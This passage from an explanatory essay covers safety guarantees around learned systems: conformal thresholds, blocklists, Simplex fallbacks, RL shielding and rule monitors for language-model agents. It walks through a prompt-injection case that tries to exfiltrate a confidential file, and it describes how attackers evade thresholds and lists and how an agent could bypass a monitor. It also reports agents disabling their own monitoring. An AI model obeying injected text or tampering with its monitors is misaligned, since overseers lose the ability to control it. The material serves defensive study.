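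Exchangeability is a reasonable assumption when nobody adapts their inputs to the threshold. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) calibrates an alarm for dangerous flight conditions this way, in a setting where nobody is trying to evade the alarm. Attackers, however, look for inputs that score below τ, so their inputs do not come from the same source as the examples. If a fifth of harmful inputs are attacks that score below τ, and the rest still match the examples, the bound on the overall miss rate rises from 1% to 20.8%.

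Even without an attacker, new kinds of harmful input can break the assumption. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) tests a partial remedy that calibrates each known group separately and uses the most cautious threshold. This keeps the average from hiding a difficult group, but gives no formal guarantee for a group the operator has never seen.

### Adding each discovered case

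When someone discovers a harmful input that got through, the operator can add it to the list, and the guarantee then covers every exact repeat. The benefit depends on how often attackers reuse their inputs. Suppose the 35,000 missed requests in the invented example are 500 texts, each sent 70 times. If the operator lists each text after its first use, only 500 requests get through. If all 35,000 texts are different, they all get through, even if the operator lists each one after its first use.

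Listing every variation of a harmful request in advance soon becomes impractical. A 20-word request with three interchangeable versions of each word can take about 3.5 billion forms, and a Bloom filter with a false positive rate of 1% would need 4.2 GB to hold the forms of that one request. Adding an input to the list after it first appears is too late to protect whoever receives the first copy.

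A discovered attack can be more useful as an example for recognizing similar attacks than as an exact entry on a list. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) compares new prompts with a store of known attacks by similarity instead of exact match. Rewording the attacks let more of them past the store, but the system's other checks kept its overall detection rate high. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) proposes a classifier that keeps learning from newly discovered attacks. In the paper's initial test, an existing guard model caught 50%, 20% and 12% of unsafe prompts under three different disguises. Retraining may help catch unlisted variations, but the list guarantees detection only for the exact cases on it.

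An operator can also misjudge safety by measuring it with discovered cases, because these are the missed inputs that someone noticed, not a random sample of harmful inputs. For the same reason, adding them to the 999 calibration examples would invalidate the 1% bound. If the operator listed the prompts from a public benchmark, the layer would score perfectly on that benchmark, but the score would provide no evidence about unlisted prompts. The evaluator therefore needs test prompts that the operator has never listed.

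The methods differ in the inputs they cover and in what an attacker must do to escape them.

| Method | Guarantee | Inputs covered | Main assumption | How an attacker escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact list | Always refused | Listed items | The filter is intact and holds the whole list, or the classifier is frozen | Alters a listed item |
| Standard form | Always refused | Inputs with the same standard form as a listed item | The designer foresaw the alteration | Uses an alteration that the conversion does not undo |
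| Perceptual hash | Always refused | Images whose hash is close to a listed one | Similar images have similar hashes | Moves the hash away while keeping the image recognisable |
| Distance-sensitive filter | Always refused | Items within distance r of a listed one | Small distances preserve harm | Makes a change larger than r |
| Randomised smoothing | Refused, with high confidence | Inputs within R of one that the smoothed classifier flags | The distance measure fits the alteration | Makes a change larger than R, or starts from an input that the classifier misses |
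| Conformal threshold | At most 1% missed on average | Future harmful inputs as a group | They are exchangeable with the examples | Chooses inputs that score below τ |

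## From lists to behaviour: fallback controllers and rule checks around learned systems

A list specifies in advance which items a safety layer must refuse. No such list exists for behaviour, because a car or an AI agent keeps encountering situations that nobody has recorded. A guarantee about behaviour therefore requires a safety condition that software can check in any situation. It also requires a fallback known to be safe, a way to switch between the learned component and the fallback that does not depend on learning, and a layer that the learned component cannot alter.

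| Part | Blocklist | Car approaching an obstacle | AI agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety condition | No listed item gets through | The car can still stop in time | No tool call breaks a written rule |
| Fallback | Refuse the item | Brake | Block the call |
| Switch | Look the item up | Compare the distance with a formula | Evaluate the rules |
| Out of the learned component's reach | The filter's bits | The brakes and the distance sensor | The rules and the record of past calls |

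The designs in the last two columns come from control engineering and computer security, so the comparison with learned Bloom filters is an inference. The general idea is older than learned filters. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex, a control engineering design, as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

### When a mistake costs only time

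A learned component is easiest to guard when software can check its answer before anyone relies on it. For example, the search of a sorted array from a predicted position, mentioned earlier, finds its item even after a bad prediction because each comparison reads the array itself. If the item at the predicted position is too small, the program looks 2, 4, 8 and so on places further along until it passes the target, then narrows the interval by repeated halving. Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii calculate that if the prediction is off by η places, the search takes at most about 2 log2 η comparisons.

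Binary search in an array of a million items takes about 20 comparisons. Starting from a predicted position that is off by 8 places cuts this to about 6. An error of 1,000 places saves nothing, and an error of 500,000 nearly doubles the work, to about 38 comparisons.

Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii call an algorithm consistent if it performs nearly as well as possible when the prediction is right, and robust if its losses stay limited however wrong the prediction is. These aims can conflict. Suppose renting skis costs $1 a day and buying them costs $100. A skier who rents for 100 days and then buys never pays more than twice the lowest possible cost. A skier who never buys because the forecast is for a short season can lose any amount if the season goes on. A compromise is to buy on day 50 if the forecast is for more than 100 days, and on day 200 otherwise. The skier then pays at most 1.5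 times the lowest possible cost when the forecast is right and at most 3 times when it is wrong. Relying more on the forecast would lower the first figure and raise the second.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives an example in which a program checks the whole answer. An engineer has a slow sorting program with a proof of correctness and a fast one without. A small verified module lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. The module then checks in one pass that the output is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program misses its deadline, the slow program does the sorting. The result is always correct, and Sha points out that this would hold even if a person replaced the fast program.

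A wrong answer does no harm here because nobody uses it before the check. A car's movement can't be undone, so the check has to come before the car moves and has to account for what could happen next.

### Simplex and the braking car

Sha notes that software often cannot check whether a controller's command is correct, but it can check whether a simpler controller could recover from the resulting state, which is enough for safety. The Simplex architecture, which Sha set out in a 2001 article, builds on this. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its three parts: a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one is in control. Engineers first used Simplex to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it was running.

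Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The car can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and the safe controller can brake at 5 m/s². Every 0.1 seconds, the monitor determines whether the learned controller may set the car's acceleration for the next step.

1. The monitor reads the speed and the distance to the obstacle.
2. It assumes the worst possible choice, full acceleration for the whole step. The car would cover 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 m and reach 20.2 m/s.
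3. It computes the distance needed to stop from that speed, 20.2² / (2 × 5) = 40.80 m.
4. It adds the two distances, which gives about 42.8 m. If the obstacle is farther away than this, the learned controller acts for one step. Otherwise the safe controller brakes.

For a speed v, a step of length T, a maximum acceleration a and a braking rate b, the learned controller may act only if the distance d satisfies

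d > vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / 2b.

Like the proof for lists, this proof has two cases. If the learned controller acts, even its worst choice leaves more room than the car needs to stop. If the safe controller brakes, each metre the car travels reduces both the distance to the obstacle and the remaining stopping distance by a metre. The car can therefore always stop in time, whatever the learned controller does. For instance, with the obstacle at 43 m, the monitor allows one more step. If the car accelerates fully during that step, the next check fails, the safe controller brakes, and the car stops 19 cm short of the obstacle.

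From 20 m/s the car needs 40 m to stop, but a monitor that waited until 40 m remained would act too late, because the learned controller could still speed up before the next check. Foo similarly notes in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's article, that nobody avoids a collision by stopping a car just before it hits the wall. The monitor must switch to the safe controller at the edge of the recovery region, the set of states from which that controller can still keep the system within its limits. For systems with many variables, Sha looks for the largest ellipsoid inside those limits such that the system, started anywhere in it under the safe controller, stays in it and settles at its target.

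A monitor that examines the actual command can be less strict. If the learned controller proposes to brake gently at 1 m/s², the same calculation gives 41.6 m, so the monitor can allow that command at 42 m, although it would reject full acceleration.

### What the braking proof takes for granted

Sha names three properties that engineers must verify in any such system. Faults in the complex component must not corrupt the simple one, the simple one must run on time, and it must work correctly despite the faults the designers allowed for. In the braking example, if the safe controller takes over even one step late while the car is still accelerating, a car that started at the 42.8 m limit hits the obstacle at about 5 m/s.

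The physical assumptions matter just as much. On a wet road where the brakes manage only 4 m/s², the same car hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s, even though the monitor applies its formula correctly. An engineer can put 4 m/s² into the formula, which raises the limit from 42.8 m to 53.0 m. The car is then safe on both surfaces, but on a dry road the monitor takes control about 10 m earlier than necessary.

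Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this loss in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*. A Simplex system can give its learned controller only as much freedom as the certified recovery region allows, so their method computes that region for the current context while the robot is running, and chooses among several safe controllers. In the braking example, this would mean one limit on dry roads and another on wet ones. Their path-following robots stayed safe under injected faults and with a learned controller trained by imitation.

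The fallback can be much less capable than the component it replaces. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. A controller that can only stop the car is enough to prevent this collision. The Boeing 777 has a more capable fallback. According to Sha, its normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that a secondary controller can handle. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years.

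A second copy of the learned controller would make a poor fallback. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that redundant copies remain vulnerable to shared design faults, which are common in learned components. It also applies the design to perception instead of control. The monitor in the braking example relies on a measured distance, and if a neural network supplies that distance and misses the obstacle, the monitor won't trigger the brakes. The distance has to come from a sensor that the engineers can verify separately.

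Most of this work guarantees only local physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that a vehicle can pass those checks while following a command that makes its mission impossible, for example by using up the budget it needs to reach its remaining checkpoints. The paper proposes checking for this as well.

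### Shielding

Simplex hands control to another controller. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) instead describes a method that removes unsafe actions and lets the learned component choose among the rest. The method is for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error and would otherwise have to try dangerous actions to learn that they are dangerous.

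One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The learned component opens and closes the inflow valve and is trained to save energy. The engineers build the shield before training starts.

1. They write the safety rule. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.
2. They write an abstract model of the tank. An open valve adds between 1 and 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. The model does not cover energy use, which is left for the system to learn.
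3. Software combines the rule and the model into a game with 602 states. In each round, an opponent picks any water level that the model permits, and the controller picks an action.
4. The software discards the states that break the rule, then any state in which every action could lead to a discarded one, and repeats this until nothing changes. The states that remain form the winning region, from which the controller can stay safe forever.
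5. While the system runs, the shield blocks every action that might lead out of the winning region.

The finished shield stops the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. An open valve must stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres and bring the level to 99, the highest safe level in the model. The shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before a closed valve may open again.

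The shield always has a safe action available, because every state in the winning region has at least one action that leads back into the region. It also interferes as little as possible. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that whenever the shield blocks an action, some environment that fits the model could have made that action lead to a violation. The braking car's recovery region serves the same purpose as the winning region, but it comes from a formula instead of a search through states.

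A shield can give the learned component a list of safe actions or correct the component's choice afterwards. Correcting the choice afterwards works even if the component was already trained without the shield. The component can also rank several actions, and the shield then picks the highest-ranked safe one.

| Simulated task | Safety rule | Time to build the shield | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
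| Robot on a 9 × 9 grid | No crashes, and no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s | No violations, faster learning |
| Robot on a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | No crashes | 0.6 s | No violations, faster learning |
| Car driving around a block | No crashes into walls | 2 s | No crashes, faster learning |
| Water tank | The rule described above | Under 1 s | Best policy reached sooner |
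| Seaquest, a submarine video game | Surface before oxygen runs out, but not early without rescued divers | Not reported | No violations, same performance |

Without a shield, the car was still crashing at the end of training. On the smaller grid, a shielded robot reached the highest reward, but an unshielded robot given large penalties for unsafe actions never did.

These results come from environments that were easy to model. The car's shield needed only to detect which sides had a wall less than 60 pixels away. In Seaquest, the learned component received only the screen image, but the shield got the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers directly from the simulator. A real submarine would need instruments that supplied such information just as reliably. Alshiekh and colleagues consider the need for a model the main drawback of their method, but an unavoidable one, because no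 method can block unsafe actions without some description of which actions are unsafe.

Software has since made the model easier to obtain, at least in simulation. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that generates the model from a simulated grid world with a single command and computes the shield once, before training. On a slippery cliff, where a step may not go as intended, the shield uses the probability of ever landing in lava and a threshold that the user chooses. The tool can generate the model because the grid world is a program with known rules, but no such program exists for a road or a hospital.

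### Rules around language-model agents

For a language-model agent, the actions to check are tool calls, and a common threat is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a monitor that runs outside the model and enforces written rules on what the model tries to do, rather than trying to detect the injected text as Chrome's classifier does.

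In one example, a user asks an agent to summarise a vendor's document and email the summary. The document contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent opens a confidential file and tries to send it there.

1. FORGE has recorded every message, tool call and result, with links to the earlier ones that may have influenced each.
2. It intercepts the email before it leaves.
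3. It follows the links back and finds that the email depends on both an untrusted document and a confidential file.
4. A rule forbids any external message that depends on both, so FORGE blocks the email and tells the agent why.

The agent can still use the same email tool to send a summary that depends only on public information. The rules are written in Datalog, a logic language in which every evaluation ends with a definite answer. In a test with 32 agents running at once, the median decision took less than a millisecond.

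FORGE guarantees that no action the rules deny will take effect, whatever the model outputs, as long as every relevant action passes through the monitor and the monitor's record is accurate. An agent that can open its own raw network connection can bypass the monitor. The rules can also be wrong, and FORGE enforces a mistaken rule exactly as written. Users can have a language model translate their instructions into Datalog, but Palumbo and colleagues stress that this translation carries no guarantee and needs checking.

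The agent must also be unable to change the rules or the monitor. Such tampering is a realistic concern, since ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out their tasks.

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE with the model GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. Each of five rounds had 97 ordinary tasks and 949 runs under attack. All four configurations below also used a simple defence that comes with the benchmark, which repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

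| Added defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A language model picks the permitted tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, rules on the origin of each action | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |
| FORGE, stricter information-flow rules | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |

The benchmark counts some attacks as successful when the agent only attempts the forbidden call. Without those, the third configuration's attack success rate falls from 0.9% to 0.2%. The remaining attacks worked through the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check, so they do not contradict the guarantee.

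With the rules against prompt injection, the agent failed to complete about a quarter of the ordinary tasks that it would otherwise have completed. But on a set of airline customer-service tasks, FORGE raised the average success rate of three newer models from 74.7% to 81.5%, and on retail tasks from 86.3% to 87.4%. In a system that searches for side effects of drugs, agents that had only written instructions made 40 unauthorised database queries in 15 runs. With FORGE they made none, and every final answer was correct with or without it. The airline results were probably better because the airline rules describe how to do the job properly, so when an action is blocked, the agent can see what it did wrong. Rules against prompt injection restrict what an agent may do after reading untrusted text, and many legitimate tasks require the agent to read such text and then act.

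*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, the Microsoft system that the stricter rules in the last row come from. FIDES labels all data by confidentiality and trustworthiness and forbids consequential actions once untrusted text has entered the agent's context. To keep the agent useful, it can store such text in variables outside the main model's context. With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in the benchmark, and with GPT-4o it completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent design.

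CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, splits work between two models. One receives only trusted instructions and writes the plan as a short program. The other reads untrusted text but has no tools and can only return data, such as a name or an address. An injected instruction can therefore corrupt a value but cannot add a step to the plan. Fixed rules check the values at each tool call. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on the 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks with a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the planner, and it completed 49. Many of the failures came from plans that did not do what the user had asked, and a stronger planner would probably reduce these failures.

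### When blocking is not safe

A monitor that can only block actions cannot make an agent do something it has left out. For example, an agent working for a security team breaks no prohibition if it never disconnects a hacked computer, but the attack continues. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore extend CaMeL to check the whole plan before any tool runs. Their software turns the plan into a model of its possible steps, and a program called a model checker searches every path for a violation. The rules can require a human to approve a disconnection first, or require the agent to eventually resolve or escalate every incident it opens.

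They wrote seven such rules and one unsafe plan to break each. The check caught all seven plans. A simplified version of CaMeL caught one, as they expected, because the other six had steps that were out of order or missing. When a plan fails, the model checker returns the path that broke the rule, which the planner can use to repair the plan.

The check treats a loop as if it might run any number of times, which accounts for every possible violation but rejects some safe plans. It also cannot use facts that emerge only during the run, such as who has access to a shared file. It could fully reproduce the security checks for 22 of CaMeL's 28 rules for tools with side effects, so CaMeL's own checks still have to run during the task.

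Doing nothing is a safe fallback only where inaction is harmless, as with an email that can wait. A car on a motorway needs a controller that brings it to a stop, and an agent handling an urgent repair needs a person or a simpler program that can finish the job.

### A learned switch to a weaker model

Some AI companies also pair a strong model with a fallback but let a learned component choose between them. In June 2026, Anthropic launched its language model Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests related to cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead, and the user is told. For flagged biology requests, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* names a newer fallback, Opus 5.

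This design broadly resembles Simplex, but its switch has no comparable guarantee. If the classifier misses a harmful request, Fable 5 receives it, and no second check is certain to catch the mistake. The fallback is safer only in that it can give a malicious user less help, and nobody has proved anything about its answers.

The evidence for the switch is therefore empirical. Anthropic reports that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that would defeat the safeguards generally. In an external partner's tests, the model complied with no harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. Anthropic considers it likely impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely and aims to make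 them slow and costly enough to detect in time.

The learned switch covers requests for which nobody has a formula, and it causes most users little disruption. Fewer than 5% of sessions triggered it on average, although some of the requests that did so were harmless. The same launch also included a switch that involves no learning, an allowlist of customers. Anthropic offers the underlying model without its cybersecurity safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5, only to approved organisations. The allowlist can guarantee who gets access to the model, but not how they use it.

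### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more ambitious project than the braking proof, which is to prove in the same way that a powerful AI system stays within acceptable limits. The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an inspectable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. For the car, the world model is the equations of motion, the specification is that the car never hits the obstacle, and the proof is the two-case argument.

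The case for this approach is that a test covers only the inputs someone has tried, as the attacks by Nasr and colleagues showed, while a proof covers every input the world model allows, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Even an untrusted AI system can write the proof, because a small program can check it.

A proof about a model does not apply where the world departs from that model. On the wet road, the monitor's calculation was valid and the car still crashed. Shielding has this limit built in. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues construct, the controller wins whenever the environment breaks the model, because the shield guarantees nothing in that case. For an AI system that acts mainly through what people read and believe, an adequate world model would have to predict how they will respond.

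Supporters can answer that a model doesn't have to be exact if it is conservative. The water-tank shield needs only a range for each flow, and a braking rate of 4 m/s² is safe on both road surfaces. Software can also compare the model with what actually happens and switch to the fallback when they disagree, but this helps only if the disagreement shows up early enough. If the car first detects the wet road when it brakes for the obstacle, the switch comes too late.

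Critics' second objection is that much real-world harm is hard to specify. Anthropic notes that the same question about a software flaw can be useful when a defender asks it and dangerous when an attacker does. The harm depends on what the person does with the answer, which no formula can determine from the text. A specification such as "cause no harm" is too vague to verify, and a precise one may leave out the harm that matters.

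A designer can still rule out some harms without defining all harm. Deciding whether an email is harmful takes much less judgment once the monitor has a record of which files the email depends on. The rule "No external message may depend on both an untrusted document and a confidential file" is precise, and FORGE can enforce it against any model. More detailed records could allow such rules to cover more harms. Dangerous advice in a written answer is much harder to define by rule, so operators still depend on classifiers and statistical bounds for it.
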